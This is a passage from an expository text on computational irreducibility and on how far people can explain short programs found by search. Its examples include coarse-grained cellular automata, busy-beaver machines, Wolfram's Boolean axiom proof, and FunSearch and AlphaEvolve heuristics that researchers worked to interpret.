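Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, revises the definitions to make them more robust. He also distinguishes between there being no faster way to compute a result and every way passing through the earlier states. The 2011 paper had included the factorial, n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n), in its list of possible irreducible functions. Computing n! seems to take about n multiplications, but one can do them in any order. For example, 4! = (1 × 3) × (2 × 4) = 3 × 8 = 24, which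 never produces 3! = 6. So a function may have no faster method and still be computable without its earlier values.

Rule 30 and rule 110 were on that list as well. Zwirn and Delahaye left open the problem of proving that any particular process satisfies their definition. Their theorem shows what would follow if rule 30 were irreducible, but not whether it is. Irreducibility may also depend on how one describes a problem. Zwirn cites a study in which Reisinger and colleagues rewrote a game that had a shortcut into an equivalent form that appeared to have none.

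### Merging cells into blocks

A process can be unpredictable in detail and still have features that people can predict. Wolfram calls these pockets of reducibility. A small example is the left edge of rule 30, where every row from step 2 onwards begins black, black, white.

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for such features systematically. Their method, coarse-graining, divides the row into blocks of N cells and samples it only every N steps. A block's pattern after N steps depends on its present pattern and those of the two blocks beside it. They then give every possible pattern a new colour, with some patterns sharing one, and test whether the colours of three neighbouring blocks always determine the middle block's next colour. If they do, the colours follow their own cellular automaton, which one can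 run without tracking the cells.

Rule 146, for example, makes a cell black if the three cells above it are 001, 100 or 111, and its patterns look random. A block of three cells counts as black if all three are black, and as white otherwise. Three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in a row. If the leftmost of the three came from 001, the cells above the next one would begin with 01, and no combination that gives black begins that way. If the leftmost came from 100, the next would have to come from 001, so the cells above the third would begin with 01. The leftmost must therefore come from 111, which forces all five cells to be black.

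So a block is black after three steps only if it and both its neighbours were black before. This is rule 128, under which black regions shrink steadily from both ends. If the longest black stretch in the starting row has 99 cells, that alone is enough to predict that no stretch of three or more will remain after 49 steps.

Israeli and Goldenfeld simplified 240 of the 256 elementary rules in this way, including rule 110. With blocks of six cells, two of rule 110's 64 patterns can share a colour, which leaves 63. With blocks of twelve, 1,131 of the 4,096 patterns become unnecessary. These simplifications discard only differences that have no lasting effect, so they reduce the work without making rule 110 predictable.

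Another simplification makes part of the behavior of rule 110, a universal system, predictable, but that part is too trivial to be of much interest. The rule can never produce the pattern 01010, so the pattern can occur only in the starting row. If blocks with this pattern are black and all others white, every block is white after the starting row.

A more interesting case is a universal automaton with 14 colours, designed by Albert and Culik. They left some entries of its rule table free, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these in so that the cell keeps its colour in those cases. Merging pairs of cells then gives a four-colour automaton that never changes. It records where three kinds of lasting structure are and leaves out the rest. One can also build an example by giving each cell a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The whole system is universal, but the digits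 are easy to predict.

The search failed to simplify sixteen rules, namely rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour reversals. It had tried every way of assigning one of two colours to each possible block of up to four cells. There are 65,534 ways for blocks of four cells and more than 4 billion for blocks of five. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that they only lacked the computing power to simplify these rules. They argue that the rule for large blocks must have a lot of structure, because the short original rule generates it. When they generated random automata whose rules had short descriptions, they could simplify nearly all of them, even after excluding some of the trivial ways of doing so.

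The trivial simplification that works for rule 110 doesn't work for rule 30, because rule 30 can produce every pattern, whatever the block size. To construct an earlier row that leads to a given pattern, one can choose the row's two rightmost cells freely and then use the reversed formula, left = new cell XOR (centre OR right), to fill in the others. A more informative simplification may exist with larger blocks, but the experiments don't show what it would predict.

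The main limitation of coarse-graining as a way to understand a program is that people can choose only among the simplified descriptions the rule allows, and these may not include the feature they care about.

### A long run with an obvious result

A program can take an extremely long time to produce a result that anyone can know in advance. One example is the two-state machine 378 from Wolfram's census, which can take 2^(n+2) − 3 steps to return an n-digit number unchanged. This is its table:

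| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | writes 0, moves right, goes to B | writes 0, moves left, stays in A |
| B | writes 1, moves left, goes to A | writes 1, moves right, stays in B |

A proof like the one for the adding machine gives both the result and the number of steps. Suppose the number ends in a 0 followed by m ones, and the head starts on the last digit in state A. The claim is that the head moves off the right-hand end in state B after 2^(m+2) − 3 steps, with these digits at their original values.

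If m = 0, the machine reads a 0, writes a 0 and moves right in state B. That takes one step, and 2^2 − 3 = 1. Suppose the claim is true for m, and let there be m + 1 ones. The machine changes the last 1 to 0 and moves left. It processes the other m ones and returns in state B to the 0 it wrote. It changes this back to 1, moves left in state A, and processes the same m ones again. When it returns a second time, it reads a 1 and moves off the end. The run consists of two complete runs for m and three extra steps, so it takes 2 × (2^(m+2) − 3) + 3 = 2^(m+3) − 3 steps.

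Given a number with a thousand 1s, the machine would need more than 10^301 steps. Someone who has read the proof can give the answer at once, because they know something about the result that makes the steps unnecessary. A long and elaborate run is therefore not evidence of irreducibility.

Wolfram's complete searches provide limited evidence of irreducibility by setting lower bounds on running time for machines of a given size. About 13,000 of the roughly 18,000 functions that three-state machines compute are each computed by only one such machine, apart from an equivalent twin. Wolfram calls these functions irreducible with respect to machines of that size. He expects that as machines get larger, more and more functions will have no significantly faster method at any size.

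A function can be irreducible in this restricted sense and still be very simple. The three-state machine mentioned earlier, number 1342057, has a running time that grows exponentially because machines that small have no room for a faster method. A four-state machine can compute the same function in about seven steps. The amount added to the input repeats with period 16, so it depends only on the input's last four binary digits, and a person could do the calculation with a table of 16 entries.

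Machine 600720, the slow three-state machine whose function no four-state machine computes significantly faster, is a more plausible candidate for lasting irreducibility. Given the input 34, it runs for 315,391 steps and returns 2^1148 − 1. Wolfram found formulas for inputs of certain special forms, but not for the vast majority of inputs. Nobody has ruled out a much faster machine with more states, and no finite number of complete searches could rule one out.

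### What it takes to understand a program

Zwirn and Delahaye write that understanding a phenomenon means being able to predict its final state from its initial conditions, or at least to anticipate it intuitively. On this definition, the premise that people can't understand a program that has no shortcut is true almost by definition. A way to predict what the program will do on every input, in full detail and much faster than by running it, would be a shortcut.

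The premise is false if understanding means knowing why a program has some particular feature. A paragraph is enough to explain why Rule 146's black regions shrink, and the explanation would still hold if the rest of the pattern were proved irreducible. The known feature can also be arbitrarily important. In the letters and digits automaton, for example, if the digits control a valve and the letters do not, an engineer can understand everything about the valve.

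The argument about oversight therefore has to show that the particular feature people care about has no shortcut. Showing that the program as a whole is irreducible isn't enough, because that leaves open whether the feature can be predicted. By Rice's theorem, no general method can decide such questions for every program, so people have to look for an argument in each case. They may fail to find one, as Wolfram did with the rule that has doubled every number up to 100,000. Even a correct argument may leave them feeling that nothing has been explained, as with the 66-step proof of the shortest axiom for logic.

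## Why a short program can be hard to explain

When people say they understand a program, they may mean that they can:

- follow each step as it runs
- predict its output without running it
- explain why it works, in terms of parts with names and jobs
- change it and know beforehand what the change will do.

The two-state machine that adds 1 allows all of these. Someone who knows that state A does the carrying can also make a machine that subtracts 1, because borrowing is like carrying with 0 and 1 swapped. Swapping them throughout the table gives a machine that turns 100 into 011. It works for every number except 0, on which it never stops.

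People can follow the steps of rule 30, but nobody knows a shortcut for computing a distant digit of its middle column, or can point to a part of the rule that makes the digits look random. In 2019, Wolfram offered prizes for proofs that the column never starts repeating and that black and white cells are equally common in it in the long run. Nobody had proved either by then.

The effect of changing the rule is just as hard to predict. Rule 30 gives a black cell for the combination 011. Changing that one entry to white gives rule 22, which makes a cell black only if exactly one of the three cells above it is black. The pattern from a single black cell is now symmetric, so the middle cell's two neighbours always match. Once the middle cell is white, the next cell down has either zero or two black cells above it, so it is white too. The middle column is therefore black in the first two rows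 and white in every row after that. The proof takes only a few lines, but it is about rule 22, and familiarity with rule 30 would not have helped.

People can also predict what some programs will do without being able to follow every step. For example, the result of machine 378 is known in advance, even when its run is far too long for anyone to watch.

### Short programs that do a lot of work

A program's length measures the size of the description, not how much computation is needed to run it. In 1988, the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of that computation, which he called *logical depth*. In simplified form, the depth of a string of digits is the running time of the fastest program that produces it and is at most s bits longer than the shortest such program. The length limit is meant to exclude programs that simply contain the string.

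A string is deep if short programs can produce it but all of them take a long time. A million zeros are shallow, because a short program prints them quickly. The results of a million coin tosses are usually shallow too, because the shortest program for them is about a million bits long and just copies them out. Machine 378's long runs don't make its output deep, because another two-state machine gives the same output after one step.

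The small programs that do the most work are known as busy beavers. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long a Turing machine of a given size can run from a blank tape and still stop. In his version of the problem, the table includes an instruction to stop. With five states and two colours, the longest run is 47,176,870 steps, and this machine achieves it:

| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
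|---|---|---|
| A | writes 1, moves right, goes to B | writes 1, moves left, goes to C |
| B | writes 1, moves right, goes to C | writes 1, moves right, stays in B |
| C | writes 1, moves right, goes to D | writes 0, moves left, goes to E |
| D | writes 1, moves left, goes to A | writes 1, moves left, stays in D |
| E | writes 1, moves right, stops | writes 0, moves left, goes to A |

After 15 steps there are six 1s in a row on the tape, and the head is in state A on the blank cell to their left. The machine keeps coming back to this arrangement with a longer block of 1s. The mathematician Pascal Michel described the pattern in general:

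- a block of 3k ones becomes a block of 5k + 6
- a block of 3k + 1 ones becomes a block of 5k + 9
- with a block of 3k + 2 ones, the machine soon stops.

From an empty tape, the block lengths are 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and 12,284. The last is 3 × 4,094 + 2, so the machine stops.

Fourteen small calculations therefore replace 47 million steps. They explain well how the machine works, but not why the run is so long. The machine stops at the first length that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. If the remainders were random, it would get past fourteen lengths about once in 300 tries. Nothing known about the rule makes a long run likely. People know about this machine because they searched a space of trillions of machines for the longest run, and this one happened to have it.

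Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the machine in 1989, and volunteers first proved in 2024 that it holds the record. The volunteers reduced the space to 181,385,789 machines, determined whether each one stops, and checked their work with the proof assistant Coq. One of these machines starts to repeat itself only after more than 10^51 steps, and each repetition takes more than 8 billion steps.

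With six states, people run into problems that nobody can solve. A machine called Antihydra in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, dropping any half that is left over. It also keeps a counter, which goes up by 2 for every even number and down by 1 for every odd one:

| Number | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 135 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 10 |

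Antihydra keeps a number and a counter, and it stops if the counter ever reaches −1, which would mean the number had been odd more than twice as often as even. People can explain the machine in these terms but still can't predict whether it will stop.

Researchers strongly suspect that the program will never halt. After about two billion numbers, the counter stands at about a billion. Suppose that whether each number is odd or even were like a fair coin flip, and let p be the chance that the counter ever gets to 1 below its current value. It either falls by 1 immediately or rises by 2 and then has to fall by 1 three times, so p = 1/2 + p³/2, which gives p ≈ 0.618. The chance that the counter ever falls by a billion is then 0.618^1,000,000,000, or less than 1 in 10^200,000,000.

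But these numbers aren't coin tosses, and nobody has a proof. The difficulty resembles that of the Collatz problem, which starts with a number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Mathematicians have been trying since the 1930s to prove that every starting number eventually leads to 1. In both problems the arithmetic is simple, but it is very hard to say anything about the pattern of odd and even numbers far ahead.

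### Parts without separate jobs

Engineers divide a system into parts so that they can check or replace one without disturbing the rest. A search that scores only results does not favor designs with such separable parts. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex produced the best-known example in 1996, when he evolved a circuit to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Its output was supposed to stay high for one tone and low for the other.

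Thompson used a chip whose logic cells and wiring depend on a string of bits that the user loads. He worked with a block of 100 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure. His genetic algorithm kept a population of 50 such strings. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played several bursts of each tone, and scored the circuit by how much its average output differed between the tones. He gave the circuit no clock, the regular signal that designers normally use to keep cells in step. This made the task look very hard, because the cells switch in billionths of a second and one cycle of even the faster tone lasts a ten-thousandth of a second. After two or three weeks and about 5,000 generations, the circuit worked almost perfectly.

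Thompson held cells at a constant value to find out which ones the circuit needed. He could do this to more than half of them without harm, but a few of the cells it did need had no wired path to the output. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. When he moved the circuit to a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

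An engineer with the wiring diagram couldn't even follow the circuit's steps, because the diagram left out some of what mattered. The diagram was also a bad guide to changing the circuit, because some cells that looked irrelevant in it were needed.

Engineers' circuits run on the same physics, but engineers take care to keep such effects from mattering. Thompson's evaluator rewarded anything that separated the two tones on that chip. Software has no stray fields, but searches over software also exploit side effects that programmers usually ignore. Massalin's program for the sign of a number contains a negation that looks useless. Without it, the program returns 0 for every positive number, because the last instruction uses the carry that the negation leaves behind.

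Massalin's program is still easy to understand, because it has only four instructions and a reader can check how each one affects the others. Four instructions form only 6 pairs, while the cells in Thompson's circuit form 4,950. So tangled parts make a program much harder to explain as it grows, but they don't rule out an explanation.

Not every search produces tangled parts. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved circuits of NAND gates while switching the goal every 20 generations between two tasks made from the same sub-problems. The circuits developed separate modules for those sub-problems, while circuits evolved for one fixed task usually did not. Like Thompson, they scored circuits only on their results, but the changing goals favoured circuits that were easy to adapt.

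### Ideas without names

A short program can be hard to explain because an explanation has to use ideas that people have, while a search can find a program without using them. Wolfram's single axiom for Boolean algebra is a good test of this, because one search found the axiom and another found the proof that it is enough to derive the rest of Boolean algebra. The proof is also a kind of program found by search, and Wolfram's software can run it to check the result.

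*Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)* (Kondylidou, Blanchette and Heule, 2026) gives a small example of the kind of step such proofs use. If the law f(f(x)) = g(x) holds for every x, there are two ways to simplify f(f(f(x))). Applying the law to the inner pair of fs gives f(g(x)), and applying it to the outer pair gives g(f(x)). So f(g(x)) = g(f(x)), which is a new law. Programs that prove theorems combine laws in this way, often a law with itself, and use the results to derive more.

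The proof of the Boolean axiom has 307 steps and fills about 30 pages, according to Wolfram's *Who Can Understand the Proof?* (2025). Its intermediate results, or lemmas, are up to 60 symbols long. It takes 104 steps just to prove that p · q = q · p, and at one point in the search for that proof, the software was considering just over a million candidate lemmas.

Lemmas save a lot of repetition. If each lemma is replaced by its own derivation, going from p · q to q · p takes 83,314 applications of the axiom, and one intermediate expression has a size of 63,245. But the lemmas don't make the proof easier to understand. Many later lemmas depend directly on a few pivotal ones, and the only pivotal one Wolfram recognised was p · q = q · p. The others are fairly short, but they don't seem to match anything in the mathematical literature. His evidence is that language models couldn't find a match,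 which is suggestive but weak.

Wolfram then tried to supply the missing ideas himself. He looked for combinations of NANDs that occur often enough to be worth naming, but naming them hardly shortened the proof. Next he had the software prove 1,341 true statements about NAND from the axiom, and found 49 lemmas that appear in every one of the proofs. They include some of the longest lemmas, rather than just the short, memorable facts one might expect, because they come from the first few steps, where the software combines the axiom with itself. Taking all 49 as given cuts the proof of p · q = q · p to 51 lemmas, but he found the shorter proof no easier to understand.

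He also asked language models for help. They often wrote incorrect proofs, for instance by assuming that (p · q) · r equals p · (q · r), which is false for NAND. When he gave them the finished proof to explain, they wrote a reasonable introduction and then repeated the steps. He ended by challenging readers to understand the proof, which he defined as being able to follow and reproduce it, ideally with an "aha!"

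### Is the proof the problem, or the theorem?

One objection to Wolfram is that a better proof may exist. Software stops at the first proof it finds, and nobody claims that this one is the shortest. Some of Wolfram's own tests show that his software can miss shorter proofs. He listed 5,062 equations that follow from the axiom in two steps, then asked the software to prove them. Its proofs most often took four steps, and one took 15. The number of steps also depends on the software used. In 2018 Wolfram reported a proof of 504 steps for one of Sheffer's three equations. However, he found that the other provers strong enough to handle the axiom give proofs much like his.

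A similar case turned out well. Tao (2025), in *A (semi)-autoformalization challenge*, asked for an alternative to a long computer proof about an unspecified operation ◇. The proof showed that if

x = x ◇ (y ◇ ((z ◇ x) ◇ y))

holds for all x, y and z, then so does

x = x ◇ (y ◇ (z ◇ (x ◇ z))).

The program Vampire had found a 62-step proof of this, which Kondylidou and colleagues call "unintelligible". Two days after Tao's post, the mathematician Michael Kinyon had a 27-step proof of a simpler and stronger result. Any operation that satisfies the first equation also satisfies x ◇ y = x, so it returns its first input. The second equation is then obvious, because its right-hand side is x combined with something.

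Bruno Le Floch, a string theorist, wrote a three-page version for human readers in about 13 and a half hours, with some help from a theorem prover. He later said it was readable mainly because its expressions were short, partly thanks to the names he had given recurring ones such as x ◇ (y ◇ x).

Kondylidou and colleagues have since automated part of this work. Their program, Krympa, breaks a proof into lemmas, uses two provers to search for a new proof of each, and assembles the shortest combination it can find. It shortened the 62-step proof to 20 steps. For 117 other proofs of at least 15 steps, the best setting reduced the average length from 26.3 steps to 11.4, and one proof went from 151 steps to 10.

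So a long, baffling proof can have a short alternative, and sometimes a simple reason behind it. This doesn't show that the Boolean axiom has such a reason. Tao's equation forces the operation to be trivial, which gave people something simple to discover. Wolfram's axiom describes NAND, whose behavior is already well known, so the question is how the equation excludes everything else. A short proof may also still be hard to understand. Krympa's 20 steps pass through long, unnamed equations, and Le Floch credited his notation as well as the length of his expressions.

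Krympa's test problems came from a project on equations with at most four operations, so they didn't include Wolfram's axiom, which has six. Running Krympa on the axiom would be an obvious experiment. *A single axiom for Boolean algebra* (Burris, 2025) drew the same project's attention to Wolfram's article. The discussion that followed was mostly about who had proved which results and about axioms for other operations, and nobody offered a simpler proof.

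Wolfram doubts that anyone will find an explanation. He thinks the theorem may "just happen" to be true, as a consequence of computational irreducibility. This goes beyond his evidence, because irreducibility is about how the work grows over longer and longer runs, and one finite proof can't establish that. In any theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, some short theorems have only extremely long proofs, with no computable limit on the length. That result doesn't apply to what follows from this axiom, because truth tables settle every equation about NAND.

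He concedes that a new abstraction might help, as complex numbers helped mathematicians find the real solutions of cubic equations. He adds that a useful abstraction would have to work for many proofs, since otherwise one could name the whole proof and call it a single step.

Mathematicians can already prove some theorems that they cannot explain. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, Williamson (2026) argues that they have for centuries used proof as a stand-in for understanding, which is hard to measure directly, but that over the past 50 years proof has become a less reliable sign of it. His main example is the theorem that four colours are enough for any map, whose proof relies on a computer check of thousands of cases. Another computer proof, about colouring whole numbers so that no a, b and c with a² + b² = c² all share a colour, takes up 200 terabytes. He expects increasingly powerful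 AI systems to produce many more proofs that don't provide understanding.

The same systems might also help to explain them. Wolfram's attempts with the language models of January 2025 failed, but by October 2026 Williamson could list several major open problems on which AI systems had made progress, so the earlier failure is poor evidence of what current models could do with Wolfram's proof.

A program may be obscure only because people haven't yet had the right idea. This possibility is hard to rule out, but it doesn't help someone who needs the explanation now. The proof of the Boolean axiom has gone unexplained for more than 25 years, and the Collatz problem has been open for much longer. But when AlphaEvolve found a program that solved a problem for Williamson and his colleagues, they needed only several days to work out why it succeeded.

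## Found programs that people came to understand

The AlphaEvolve program that Williamson's team came to understand in several days is one of a handful of found programs that people have seriously tried to explain. Some of these attempts ended in a complete proof, others in a rough description that doesn't quite fit the program. The most thorough attempt dates from the 1990s and concerns a cellular automaton that finds the majority state among its cells.

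### A cellular automaton that takes a vote

In the density classification task, a ring of black and white cells must turn entirely black if most cells start black, and entirely white if most start white. This is trivial for a program that can count the cells, but hard for a cellular automaton, because each cell updates using only the colours of nearby cells. One obvious rule gives each cell the majority colour among itself and the three cells on either side. In tests, this rule never produced the right answer, because solid blocks of both colours form and persist.

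Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das describe 300 runs of a genetic algorithm on this task in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*. A rule that depends on seven cells has a table of 2^7 = 128 entries, so there are 2^128 possible rules. Each run bred a population of 100 rules for 100 generations, scoring them on rings of 149 cells. The team then tested winning rules on 10,000 random rows, which are harder because the two colours are almost equally common. Every run ended in one of three strategies. The percentages below are for one rule of each kind.

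| Strategy | Runs | Correct, 149 cells | Correct, 599 cells | Correct, 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always turn the same colour | 11 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Expand any long block of one colour | 280 | 66% | 52% | 50% |
| Compare the sizes of regions | 9 | 78% | 74% | 73% |

The block-expanding rule in the table turns the ring black unless the ring contains about eight white cells in a row, in which case that block expands to fill the ring. A long white block is a reasonable clue that white is in the majority. But in a longer ring, such a block will probably appear by chance whichever colour is ahead, so the rule's answer is no better than a guess.

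The best of the nine remaining rules was harder to explain, and reading its 128 table entries didn't help. Crutchfield and colleagues noticed that after a few steps the ring consists almost entirely of three regular patterns: solid white, solid black and a checkerboard. They built a filter that scans the ring and blanks out every cell belonging to one of these patterns, leaving only the boundaries between them. They call these boundaries particles, because they travel at fixed speeds and turn into other boundaries when they collide. This rule has six kinds of particle and a few kinds of collision.

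That list is enough to follow the vote by hand. A boundary with black on its left and white on its right stays where it is, but one with the colors reversed immediately breaks up into a checkerboard, which grows by one cell per step in each direction.

Suppose a ring of 149 cells has settled into a block of 80 black cells and a block of 69 white ones. The checkerboard spreads into each block at one cell per step, so after 69 steps the white block is gone and 11 black cells are left. The checkerboard then hits the standing boundary, which creates a new boundary that moves three cells per step, with black behind it. Black now gains three cells per step at one end and loses one at the other, so it takes over the 138 checkerboard cells in another 69 steps, leaving the whole ring black, which is the correct result.

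Smaller contests work in a similar way. If 20 white cells and 30 black ones lie between two standing boundaries, the collisions leave 10 white and 40 black. The local majority has grown, and the new boundary between white and black takes part in later contests with more distant regions.

The team tested this explanation by building a model that contained only the particles, their speeds, their collisions and how often each kind occurs once the ring has settled. It predicted a success rate of 77.5%, exactly the measured rate. They also modelled five of the rule's ancestors from the same run. Most of the predictions were close, and the worst was 74.7% against a measured 69.1%. They traced that error to a long-lived pattern missing from their list.

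The particles also explain why some rules do worse than others. In another of the nine, the two sides of the growing region approach their targets at different speeds, which biases the result. For example, a ring that had settled into 85 black cells and 64 white ones turned white. That rule is right only 64% of the time on rings of 999 cells.

They could also tell when a feature became useful. The checkerboard first appeared in a rule from generation 8, and altering the table entries that sustain it did not change that rule's score. By generation 17, suppressing the checkerboard cut the success rate from about 60% to 54%.

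The explanation covers only what happens after the ring has settled, not how the 128 entries turn a random row into regular patterns. Some of the mistakes happen in that earlier stage. One row that was 48% black settled into regions containing 65 black cells and 44 white ones, with the remaining cells in neither colour's regions. The particles then produced the answer black, which was correct for those regions but wrong for the original row.

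No rule of this kind can be perfect, as Land and Belew proved in 1995. A perfect rule must eventually turn a row with a single black cell white, so at some step a mostly white row has to lose black cells. A longer row can be made from many copies of that mostly white row, laid end to end, plus a solid black stretch just long enough to put black in the majority. In the next step nearly every copy loses at least one black cell, while the solid stretch can change only near its ends. With enough copies, white is now in the majority, so the rule will go on to turn the row white, which is wrong because black started in the majority.

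The proof does not rule out a simple solution that uses more than one rule. *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules* (Fuks, 1997) uses two elementary rules, one after the other. Under rule 184, each black cell moves one place to the right if that place is white. This spreads out the black cells without changing their number, until only the majority colour has any adjacent pairs. Rule 232, a majority vote among three cells, then spreads that colour over the whole ring. The method never fails, but something outside the automaton has to switch the rules at the right time.

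### A symmetry in FunSearch's code

FunSearch's programs are written in Python, so people can look for ideas in the code as well as in its behaviour. Romera-Paredes and colleagues did this while working on cap sets in very high dimensions. The largest cap set in n dimensions grows roughly like c^n for some number c, and one can prove a lower bound on c by finding suitable sets of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s. The set of 3,003 vectors mentioned earlier is one of these.

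FunSearch had produced a program that builds a smaller set, with 792 strings of twelve digits. When the researchers read the code, they noticed that it handled the digits in four groups of three. Rotating the digits within any group, for example from 012 to 201, leaves the set as a whole unchanged, a symmetry that nobody had asked for.

They then searched only for sets with the same kind of symmetry. There are 27 possible groups of three digits, but only 11 if rotations count as the same. For strings of 24 digits, this reduces the number of cases from 3^24 (about 282 billion) to 11^8 (about 214 million). The largest set they found raised the proven minimum for c from 2.2180 to 2.2202. The true value could still be much higher, since the best upper limit is about 2.76.

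So the researchers understood one feature of the program well enough to improve on its result. That doesn't mean they knew why sets with this symmetry should be large. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician who worked on FunSearch, returned two years later to its 512-point cap set in eight dimensions in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues, 2026). He and his coauthors write that they have no satisfying account of why the set is so large, and that there may not be one.

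### A construction that works at every size

The same paper contains the program that Williamson's team explained. In the problem it addresses, two orderings of n objects are linked if swapping two objects turns one into the other. The team wanted to find a large hypercube in this network. A hypercube of dimension d is a set of 2^d orderings that behave like the settings of d independent switches. For even n, the team's own method scored 2n − 4 on a closely related measure, and they wanted to know whether anything could beat it.

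AlphaEvolve found something better overnight, after trying a few thousand programs at a cost of roughly $70 in model calls. The winning program was long, and most of it did nothing useful. It contained an optimisation routine that the team believes almost never runs, and a search through many constructions that always picks the same one. When the number of objects is a power of two, the part that matters produces these scores:

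| Objects | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team's own method | 12 | 28 | 60 | 124 |
| AlphaEvolve's construction | 12 | 32 | 80 | 192 |

The construction is very simple. The first ordering comes from numbering the positions from 0, writing each number in binary and reversing its digits. With eight objects, 1 is 001, which becomes 100, or 4, and 3 is 011, which becomes 110, or 6. The full list is 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7. The second ordering is the same list backwards, and the hypercube consists of all the orderings between the two in a standard ranking.

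Once they had seen this, Ellenberg and colleagues could prove that for 2^m objects the hypercube always has dimension m × 2^(m−1), and could say exactly which orderings belong to it. Such orderings were already known in numerical integration, although the team found no sign in the logs that AlphaEvolve had taken them from that literature.

They had found the pair for eight objects before the search, but they didn't notice the reversed digits until they saw a program that produced such a pair for any power of two. One advantage of searching for programs instead of answers is that a general program has to make explicit a pattern that can be hard to see in a single solution.

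The search nearly lost the pattern, however. Some earlier programs in the same run had reversed the digits, but they scored badly when n wasn't a power of two. The evaluator added up the scores for every n from 10 to 50, so these programs died out, and digit reversal had to appear again in a program that also worked well for the other sizes.

### Readable code that experts struggled to explain

The bin-packing heuristics from FunSearch are much shorter than AlphaEvolve's program but were harder to explain. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) examines two of them, c12 and c14, and another heuristic from a later system called EoH.

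c12 was the easiest. FunSearch evolved it for bins of capacity 150 and items evenly spread between 20 and 100 in size. The code is a list of eleven cases that give a bin a score according to how much space would remain after adding the item. Five of the cases never affect a decision. What is left amounts to this: use a bin if at most 7 units would remain, and otherwise take the first bin where more than 21 would remain.

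Like the agent's bin-packing rule, c12 saves a bin for later items when adding the current one would leave a sizeable gap that no item could fill. Herrmann and Pallez wrote a tidier version of c12 based on this reading. The two versions used the same number of bins in 68.8% of their tests and differed by one bin in the rest. Both use about 2% fewer bins than Best Fit on sequences of 500 items. With fewer than about 90 items, c12 does worse than Best Fit because too few items arrive to fill the gaps it has saved.

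c14 is only a few lines long, but far more obscure. FunSearch evolved it for bins of capacity 100 and a different mix of items, in which only about one in twelve is smaller than 20. If an item has size s and a bin has b units left, the code first computes

(b − 100)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³.

It makes this number negative unless the item fits exactly. Then comes the strange part: it subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. A bin's final score therefore depends on its neighbour. Here is the calculation for an item of size 20, with two open bins followed by an empty one:

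| | First bin | Second bin | Empty bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space left | 40 | 80 | 100 |
| Score before subtraction | −184 | −37 | −26 |
| Final score | −184 | **147** | 11 |
| Space left, with the open bins swapped | 80 | 40 | 100 |
| Score before subtraction | −37 | −184 | −26 |
| Final score | −37 | −147 | **158** |

In the first case, the item goes into the bin with 80 units left. In the second, c14 opens a new bin, although only the order of the two available bins has changed. It is hard to think of a good reason for this.

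At this point Herrmann and Pallez gave up on reading the code and ran c14 on 50,000 items, comparing each decision with that of Worst Fit, which uses the open bin with the most space. The two usually agreed when both reused an open bin, but c14 often opened a new one when Worst Fit would have left a gap of less than about 20. So c14 uses an exact fit if there is one, otherwise a bin that will have plenty of space left, and otherwise a new bin. That is roughly c12's strategy, but the number 20 appears nowhere in c14's code. The description is also approximate, and c14 departs from it noticeably often.

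They concluded that c14 isn't interpretable, because nobody could have told from the code that it would beat Best Fit. That test is demanding, because a person might understand what a program does without being able to predict how well it performs. Their account of how they worked is more persuasive. They needed expertise in scheduling and several rounds of experiments, and found that they had studied c14 as they would have studied a program whose code they couldn't see.

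From this analysis they designed a family of simpler heuristics with two thresholds, a and b. If some bin would have at most a units left after adding the item, the heuristic puts the item in the bin where it fits most tightly. Otherwise, it uses one of the standard methods to choose among the bins that would have at least about b units left. If there are none, it opens a new bin. They picked the thresholds for each mix of items by trying many combinations, which took a few minutes on a laptop.

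| Mix of items | a | b | Improvement on Best Fit | Improvement on FunSearch's heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread, bins of 150 | 5 | 24 | 2.71% | 0.71% over c12 |
| Few small items, bins of 100 | 1 | 21 | 3.39% | 0.12% over c14 |

The improvement over c14 is tiny, but the new heuristic is much easier to explain. However, if unusually many small items arrive, it may leave useful space empty in every bin, and in the worst case it could need about a quarter more bins than necessary.

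The simpler heuristics also did better on other mixes of items, but that comparison favours them because Herrmann and Pallez chose new thresholds for each mix and left c12 and c14 unchanged. They acknowledge that their own method would also be specialised if its thresholds were fixed. The real advantage of the simpler heuristics is that someone who understands the idea behind them knows what to adjust.

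c12 and c14 clearly don't transfer well. On one mix with mostly large items, c14 did so badly that its results wouldn't fit on the chart. A benchmarking study by Sim, Renau and Hart, also from 2025, had already found that many heuristics evolved with language models work well only on a narrow range of problems. Ellenberg and colleagues describe the same thing in mathematics, where a program that FunSearch evolved for one size of grid did poorly on larger ones. An explanation can reveal such limits in advance: anyone who knows that c12 saves gaps for items of at least 20 can see that it may waste space if many items are smaller.

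Herrmann and Pallez doubt that these heuristics count as a mathematical discovery, partly because they found no earlier work on these particular mixes of items. They also concede that knowing something better than Best Fit existed may have helped them. FunSearch's results gave them a place to look, although its code gave little indication of what they would find.

### Experiments with other readers

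Experts produced all of these explanations, and some of those experts had also run the searches. A few experiments have tested whether other people can make use of a program that a machine has learned. These experiments follow a 1980s proposal by the computer scientist Donald Michie that the strongest kind of machine learning should also teach people to do the task better.

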